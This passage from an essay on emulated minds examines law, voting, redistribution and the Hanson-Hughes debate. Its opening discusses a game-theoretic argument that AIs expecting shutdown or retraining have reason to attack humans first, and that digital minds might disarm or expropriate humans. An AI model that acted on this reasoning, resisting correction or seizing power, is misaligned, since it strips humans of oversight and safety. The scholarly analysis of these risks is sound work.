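Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein think present law creates these incentives. An AI is its company's property, so the company has strong reason to shut it down or retrain it if its goals are wrong, and an AI that expects this has reason to attack first. Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, because it already expects the worst even if it doesn't attack.

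Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not reliably help either. Suppose AIs can obey while humans exploit them, and humans hand over part of the 5,000 they gain from attacking an unresisting opponent. If humans give up 1,500, the AIs get more than the 1,000 they would get by attacking, and humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if attacking an unresisting opponent yields only 3,999, no such deal exists, because the AIs need more than 1,000 and humans need more than 3,000.

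Contracts work differently because each trade makes both sides richer. In the model, an honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. The two sides could not just sign a contract not to attack, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce a sale of computing time or a vaccine formula, and the prospect of many such sales gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. Both sides might still attack, because neither wants to be peaceful while the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

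Their count of trades leaves out impatience, which they say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only for very patient traders. If each trade counts w times as much as the one before, as in Ann and Ben's weekly swaps, trading forever is worth 3 / (1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. At 0.99, it is worth only 300. The fast emulation who put a weight of 0.43 on next month's deal with a human would value all future trade with that human at about 5. Larger trades would help, but fast emulations would need very large ones.

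The model also requires that humans have something to sell, whereas Assadi assumes that they might live entirely on their investments. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, meaning that a person can profitably sell work to someone who is better at it. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do them because her half-hour is worth $500. An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay humans to maintain its servers. If it were short of energy, which humans also need, it might prefer to let them starve.

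Unrestricted copying makes this a weak protection among emulations. If the lawyer can create another lawyer for $10,000 a year, her half-hour is no longer scarce. A human may still find buyers for her work, but only at a price that competes with a copy's upkeep, which is too little for her to live on. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, partly because AIs that coordinated easily with many copies of themselves might lose their incentive to cooperate. Hanson's scenario depends on this kind of copying.

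The remaining reason for the strong to keep such a law is that fighting destroys resources. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each could expect 40% from fighting and should accept any peace that gave it more. If the strong would instead win 95% of the time, they could expect 76% from war, so the weak could safely hold up to 24%. If the strong would win 99.9% of the time and the war would destroy only 1%, the weak could safely hold only about 1%. Hume's creatures can do no damage at all, so they could not safely hold anything.

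Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans might discourage an attack by building a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips. The threat would be extremely serious for emulations, who need chips to live. It would also give them a strong reason to disarm humans, and even peaceful clans might support this.

Humans would be the stronger side at first. Salib and Goldstein describe the Thucydides trap, in which a power that expects a rival to overtake it attacks while it still can. Humans who expected to lose control might try to make emulations obey by threatening to delete them. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that such threats can work on AIs only if their designers keep a permanent advantage in information and force, and proposes a mutually beneficial social contract instead. Early on, when humans owned the hardware and controlled the courts, they could offer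 emulations a good bargain. They would have much less to offer later, so the contract would have to last after one side no longer needed it.

### What emulations would keep from their human lives

A sharp line between humans and emulations could be hard to draw, because emulations would start out inside human institutions and could keep their savings in the same funds as humans. If a human's pension fund also held the savings of a million retired emulations, a thief who emptied it would rob them too. To rob only the humans, the thief would first have to find out which accounts were theirs. Separate funds for biological humans would be much easier to seize.

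Humans could also get help in judging a treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that no human could tell an honest proposal from a swindle. Tom could ask the emulation of an old friend, who could do a subjective year of study on a proposal in about nine hours. She might have come to see things as other emulations do, but he would have known her before the scan.

Personal ties would protect very few people directly. If a thousand people supplied most of the emulations and each had 50 close friends and relatives, those ties would cover 50,000 people out of about eight billion. A clan of a billion copies might all love the same mother, but they could protect her specifically and still rob everyone else. A copy running a thousand times faster than a human would also experience a thousand years in one calendar year, so its memories of her would be that old.

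Human nature does not clearly favour property either. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherers expected a successful hunter to give his kill to the group. They ridiculed, shunned or sometimes murdered those who refused. Assadi takes this as evidence that respect for property comes more from coordination than from instinct, so AIs could learn it without human instincts. Emulations, however, would have those instincts. An emulation who worked nearly all her waking hours for a subsistence wage might resent an idle human shareholder much as Boehm's hunter-gatherers resented a hunter who kept his meat.

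## Who would make the law, and what it would leave out

If emulations had the vote and resented idle shareholders, they could take the shareholders' wealth legally by raising the tax on shares to 100%, and the courts would help them collect it. So Tom's savings depend on who can change the law as well as on whether people obey it.

Hanson wants a law of property and contract that both sides can accept, but this description doesn't settle most of the hard cases. Property law could let either a company or Ruth own her archive, and contract law could either hold Ruth 4 to her promise to end at six or refuse to enforce it. Whoever chooses between these rules will be guided by what they think matters. This is the best reason for thinking, as Hughes does, that good law depends on good values.

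Hanson could answer that rules can also come from bargaining between parties who share no values, as with Kant's devils. But what people get from a bargain depends on how well they could do without it, so a retired human with nothing to sell would probably do badly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that dividing resources by bargaining power comes close to letting might make right. Bargaining power also gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak out of concern for them.

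### Buying an election with copies

Democracies usually settle such questions by voting. Suppose 10 million emulations vote on a tax on copying, with 5.5 million in favour and 4.5 million against. A clan that would lose heavily from the tax needs just over a million more votes to defeat it. At $27 a day each, a million copies who exist only on election day would cost about $27 million. If voting takes one minute of experience and the copies end straight afterwards, they would cost about 2 cents each, or about $19,000 in total.

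The tax's supporters can make copies too, so the result comes to depend on how much each side spends. At $27 a vote, if the clan spends $50 million and the supporters spend $10 million, the clan's side wins by about 6.3 million votes to 5.9 million.

One remedy is to make new copies wait before they can vote. In *Ideas wanted*, a discussion that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened on democracy among emulations, a commenter pointed out that parents can teach children their values, but the children can't vote for 18 years. A one-year wait would raise the cost of running a million voters to $10 billion. But the copies could work during that year, and even emulations on subsistence wages pay for their own upkeep. The clan whose labour employers most wanted would therefore get its votes for free. Short-term copies, who do most of the work in Hanson's scenario, would not last long enough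 to vote.

If a trillion emulations and eight billion humans each had one vote, humans would have about 0.8% of the total. Shulman and Bostrom note that ordinary democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to control welfare payments and the system of property.

### Other ways to count votes

Another commenter in *Ideas wanted* asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since she would live through forty years of a four-year government. This is a reasonable argument, but a reply pointed out that if money buys speed, the rule gives more power to the rich. An emulation's running cost is roughly proportional to her speed, so votes weighted by speed are close to votes weighted by spending on hardware. If the trillion emulations ran at a thousand times human speed, the human share of the vote would fall to about 0.0008%. Retired emulations who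 had slowed down to save money would also lose most of their votes.

The total number of votes could instead stay fixed, so that anyone who makes a copy has to share her vote with it. This option, which Shulman and Bostrom mention, removes the incentive to make copies for an election. But if all trillion emulations came from 1,000 people, they would have 1,000 votes between them, against eight billion for biological humans. The emulations would do nearly all the work and have almost no say, which would give them little reason to respect the result.

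A clan could also vote as a unit. In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's suggestion that clans are a natural unit for political representation. In a clan of a billion members, 510 million could then decide how the clan voted, and the other 490 million would have no influence. In 2006, Hanson had leaned towards treating copies as separate people because he expected them to diverge quickly.

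Hughes suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. To compare these rules, suppose a society has 1,000 biological humans, a clan A with 6,000 members, a clan B with 1,000 members, and eight clans with 100 members each. Members of clan B run at ten times human speed, and everyone else runs at human speed.

| Rule | Humans | Clan A | Clan B | Small clans |
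|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 11% | 68% | 11% | 9% |
| Votes weighted by speed | 6% | 34% | 56% | 4% |
| One vote per original person | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| One vote per clan, with humans as one clan | 9% | 9% | 9% | 73% |

Each rule gives a majority to a different group. With two chambers, clan A would control the one for bodies and biological humans the one for personalities. A new law would need the support of both, so clan A could not tax away the humans' shares and the humans could not ban copying. This would suit Hanson's purposes because existing property would be hard to vote away, but a law that let humans own emulations would be just as hard to repeal. Hughes offered the idea tentatively and said he found the whole prospect troubling.

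The members of this society can't settle the matter by voting, because someone first has to decide how to count the votes. Whoever decides will need a view on whether a clan is one person or thousands, and whether a fast life counts for more than a slow one.

Competition would also change what the voters want. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that if evolution among digital minds goes unregulated, whatever reproduces fastest in the short run will override the values of existing electorates. For example, if employers prefer to copy people who have no interest in trade unions, few voters will soon want unions.

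### The debate between Hanson and Hughes

Hughes had worried about this kind of selection in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), where he called Hanson's 1994 essay a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and objected to it on a mailing list. Their exchange appeared as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007).

Hughes described a society in which a few very successful emulations ruled over the rest, who worked for subsistence. Hanson replied that he had predicted no ruling elite and had not discussed wealth inequality among emulations. His essay had suggested taxing emulations to help people who lost out, so he had not dismissed redistribution. He also denied being a libertarian, and said he had started with a lightly regulated world because economists usually begin with the simplest case.

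Hughes conceded that the essay did not explicitly describe a concentration of wealth, and he apologised for his tone. But he pointed out that Hanson had recommended the tax only as preferable to a ban if voters forced politicians to act. He also thought Hanson's enthusiasm for the future described in the essay was plain. By the end, he accepted Hanson's assurance that the essay was meant as a forecast, but he remained sceptical because it left out so much of what democracies could do.

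Hanson's defence of his method is fair. The researcher Anders Sandberg, in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, similarly treats the book's scenario as a starting point for studying other policies. But a lightly regulated world also results from a political choice, so readers could easily mistake a forecast of it for a recommendation, especially when the forecaster says almost everyone could be better off.

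### Limits on copying and work

Hughes wanted limits on how many copies emulations could make. He argued that the right to reproduce must be balanced against other rights, and that people who might exist have no right to be created. He also proposed a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or implants that make workers loyal, and a rule that every emulation spend at least 30% of her computing time on herself. A basic income would support people whose labour had lost its value. If the economy began to double every few weeks, he wanted governments to slow it down.

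Hanson replied that the only way to raise wages far above the cost of an emulation is to prevent most emulations from existing. In the contract lawyers' market, a minimum wage of $40,000 would leave work for only 6,250 of the 100,000 lawyers, so the other 93,750 would never be created. Hughes accepted that regulation would reduce the number of emulations. He compared it to laws that sent children to school instead of factories, which reduced the financial incentive to have children.

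How many lives a regulation prevents depends heavily on the regulation. If unregulated lawyers work all the time, Hughes's 30% rule would cut each one's working time to 70%. Each lawyer would still need $10,000 a year, so the price of a full year's work would have to rise to about $14,300. At that price, clients would buy 49,000 years of work, enough to employ 70,000 lawyers. The rule would prevent 30,000 lives, compared with 93,750 for the minimum wage, and every remaining lawyer would have some time of her own but still no savings.

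The 50-hour week would need careful drafting. An employer could wake a rested copy every morning, work her for ten hours and end her that evening. No copy would work more than ten hours in her life, so the employer would comply with the law while keeping the job going all week. To prevent this, the law would have to count the hours of all the copies together, or require time off for each copy before she ends.

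Hanson also doubted that anyone could enforce high wages. In his example, an emulation costs $1 a year to run, the legal wage is $100 a year, and John Smith needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year. Running 10,000 secret copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would be unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or work out how many people each product must have taken to make. The rules would also have to apply worldwide, or businesses could move to places without them. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise wages to no more than about ten times the unregulated level.

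Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. He pointed out that employers already evade minimum wages and some still keep slaves, and that the usual response is to strengthen enforcement. He expected technology to make surveillance cheaper, so that voters could decide how much of it they wanted. Drivers in Connecticut, for example, exceeded the speed limit every day because enough police to stop them would cost too much. If automatic detection made enforcement cheap, voters would have to decide whether they wanted to keep the limit or raise it.

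This is a good answer on cost, but it makes the government's own values matter more. Officials who could search every computer for hidden workers could also search for dissidents. Hughes acknowledged that democracies can destroy liberties and waste enormous sums on enforcement, citing the American response to terrorism.

### Who the poor would be

Hughes wanted to redistribute wealth from rich to poor. Hanson asked him several times whom he meant, because people in this society could be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied rarely or often. Those three distinctions give eight classes, and which class is poorest depends on how one measures poverty.

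| Person | Income | Cost of staying alive | Income of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, a biological human | $15,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Ruth, with a million copies | $10,000 each | $10,000 each | $10 billion |
| Ben, a single emulation | $12,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |

Counted individually, Ruth's copies have the lowest incomes. Tom is the only one who can't cover his basic costs. If each clan counts as one person, Ben is the poorest and Ruth is a billionaire. Hanson added that the poorest of all might be the emulations that regulation prevents from existing. Counted per head, a tax on emulations to support biological humans would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

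Hughes first answered that taking from the rich and giving to the poor would be enough, whatever their number or form. When pressed, he said he could support a roughly equal society without settling these cases, but he agreed that whether to treat a clan as one very rich person or many poor ones was a serious problem. Hanson's criticism seems right here, because a tax office can't send out payments until it knows whether Ruth should pay or receive. But measuring income per head also involves a moral judgement, since it assumes that each copy counts as a separate person.

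Hanson and Hughes partly agreed about Tom. Hanson thought Tom's higher living costs should count for something, but much less if he had refused the chance to become a cheaper emulation. Hughes also thought people who turned down such technology would have a weak claim to special help, but he disliked the idea of treating everyone who stayed biological as undeserving and wanted a more attractive way for the two groups to live together. Both views would weaken the claim of someone who refused because he believed a scan would kill him and leave a copy in his place.

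Hanson's position also assumes that emulations matter as much as humans do. Caplan complained on Econlib that *The Age of Em* quietly relies on this assumption, citing the book's scant coverage of the lives of biological humans. Hanson called this a complaint about language and emphasis. But the assumption affects policy, because if emulations felt nothing, limiting their numbers would deprive nobody of a good life.

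### A peaceful society that is still bad

Even if everyone kept the law, competition would still favour some minds over others. Alexander notes in his review that Hanson's society, like the one in *Brave New World*, has little crime, enough food and full employment. He worries that employers could ignore the moral objections of 99% of people by copying the 1% who had none. He imagines them adjusting emulated brains to act as if on permanent stimulants, or controlling the parts that produce a feeling of reward. He considers the second worse than slavery, yet a worker who had agreed to it would have no complaint under a simple law of contract.

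Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) extends this argument. In its first scenario, as Hughes summarises it, people hand over more and more of their knowledge, memory and personality to outside services until only a shallow decision-making module remains. The economy might then be full of intelligent activity with no conscious being left to enjoy it. In the second scenario, which Bostrom calls "all work and no fun", people who give up everything that makes life meaningful outcompete those who don't. Hughes thought this resembled the world in Hanson's 1994 essay.

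Neither outcome would require a large advantage. Suppose half of all emulations enjoy music and friendship and the other half have lost interest in both. If the first group's numbers fall by 1% a week relative to the second, it will make up about 37% of the population after a year and about 0.5% after ten. This can happen without anyone being robbed or killed, because employers only have to buy fewer copies of people in the first group.

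Selection need not make workers miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns readers not to assume that an emulation would feel the way they themselves would if they had to work constantly and never see their families again. How people generally feel at work would be a somewhat better guide, but it could also mislead, since employers would choose people unusually good at the job, many of whom might love it. But employers would be selecting for output, so workers would be happy only to the extent that happiness raised their output or didn't reduce it.

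Part of Hanson's reply is that a poor life can still be worth living. He told Hughes that creating someone with such a life is a good deed, and that he is grateful to those who created him. Hughes asked whether this committed Hanson to the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, much happier one. Hanson answered that the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him.

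For someone who adds up well-being in this way, the choice between 100,000 lawyers earning $10,000 and 6,250 earning $40,000 depends on how good their lives are. The larger group is 16 times the size, so it has more total well-being unless the better-paid lawyers' lives are at least 16 times as good, which could happen if the poorer lives were only just worth living. Hanson granted that the value of extra lives need not decide the matter. Those who agree with Hughes that nobody owes anything to people who don't yet exist would not make this calculation.

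Values have always changed. Farmers lived in ways that their foraging ancestors would have disliked, and modern people live in ways that would have horrified many farmers. Hanson says that being an emulation will seem good to most emulations. He advises readers who object to the emulations' society to look at it first from the emulations' point of view and to hear their criticisms of ours. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he noted that Alexander accepted nearly all the book's main claims about what would happen.

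Alexander agrees that many of our ancestors would be appalled by us, and that it is hard to object to happy workers on purely utilitarian grounds. He replies that his values may be provincial and arbitrary, but they are still his and he would make great sacrifices to defend them. A better argument for his side is that the workers' approval of their society is weak evidence that it is good. Suppose an employer offers the same harsh life to 1,000 people, 999 refuse, and the employer makes a billion copies of the one who accepts. Everybody in that society would approve of it, and the same would be true if the life on offer were much worse, as long as one person accepted it. Their approval is better evidence that they are not suffering, which does answer some of the fears.

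A law could forbid employers to control a worker's sense of reward, or require them to leave her time for friendship. But someone who values those things has to propose it, and enough people have to support it before competitors replace them. Bostrom considered banning the technologies behind his two scenarios but thought the drawbacks would be too great. He preferred a singleton that could limit and steer competition. Hughes recommended Bostrom's essay as a model, though he doubted that the public would welcome rule by a despot or a very powerful AI, or would trust a universal moral code to restrain everyone.

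### What Shulman and Bostrom propose

In two joint papers, Shulman and Bostrom try to work out what such rules should contain. Both papers cover digital minds in general. The first begins with the possibility of "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. An emulation might qualify just because she needs few resources to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, there would be a strong moral case for giving them that energy in a shortage.

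A very large population of emulations would make an ordinary welfare system hard to maintain. A budget of $80 trillion, enough to give every human $10,000, would come to about $79 each if shared equally with a trillion emulations. If the government instead paid whoever would benefit most, nearly all the money would go to the emulations. To maintain the system, the government would have to favour humans or restrict copying.

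Shulman and Bostrom defend restrictions by asking what people would accept for themselves. If humans could put garden waste into a machine and produce a baby every few minutes, most societies would probably limit its use. They might issue permits, or require parents to set aside enough money in advance to meet the child's needs. A similar rule for emulations therefore need not rest on prejudice against software.

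To set the size of the deposit, lawmakers would have to decide whether Ruth 4 is owed only the life she agreed to or the indefinite one she could have had. Ruth 4 agreed to one day at human speed, which would cost $27. Supporting her indefinitely would take $200,000, assuming a cost of $10,000 a year and a 5% return. Requiring the larger deposit would end the use of short-term copies, while requiring the smaller one would hardly affect it.

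Most of the other proposals also combine a rule a court could apply with a judgement the court could not make from the rule alone.

| Proposed rule | Moral judgement behind it |
|---|---|
| Creators share their vote with their copies | Whether copies are one political person or several |
| Illegally made copies have less political power | Whether an innocent copy may lose rights to deter her maker |
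| No one may create a mind that would lack a good enough life | What makes a life good enough |
| Minds that can consent may work only if they do | Whether consent counts when employers select for it |
| Humans keep a minimum share of all resources | Why those who came first may keep more than others need |

Bostrom and Shulman present their propositions tentatively, but they are firm that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They also hold that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run such minds, including private computers. This is much closer to Hughes's position than to the light regulation in Hanson's scenario.

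They say consent does not reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult. Their example is an unusually compliant individual who copies itself until it forms an enormous exploited underclass. They also advise against making minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to have been made. This advice conflicts with Hanson's view only if the copies would be miserable, since he too is defending lives worth living.

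They compare three policies for sharing resources. The first gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. To someone who wants the most total well-being, the third is about 99.99% as good as the second. Most humans might find the third over 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If the economy doubled every month, 0.01% of it would match today's entire output after a little over 13 months. The compromise would be much less attractive to humans before then. In the later paper, they also mention larger shares, such as 10% for present humanity, but consider the case for them weaker.

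A small share is safe only if the majority keeps respecting it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to keep the arrangement, and ask whether it is wrong to design someone's preferences for this purpose. They give two reasons why this might be more acceptable than genetically engineering a child to be obedient. Programmers have to give a new AI some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. Designers might also be able to make these preferences consistent, so that no hidden part of the AI resents the result.

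Both reasons are weaker for emulations. An emulation has an obvious default, the person as she was when scanned. She also has that person's other wishes, which might conflict with any new loyalty. Shulman and Bostrom themselves say that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of, and that an emulation is too much like a human for her differences to justify worse treatment. Altering Ruth to make her respect Tom's property would therefore be about as objectionable as doing the same to a biological accountant.

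One of their safeguards would let emulations protect their values without lawmakers having to decide which values are good. Before a change to someone's mind became permanent, an earlier saved version of her could examine the effects and veto it. If an employer wanted to remove Ruth's interest in music, the version of Ruth saved on Monday could wake up, talk to the altered copy and refuse the change. But the employer could avoid the veto by leaving Ruth alone and copying another bookkeeper who had never cared for music.
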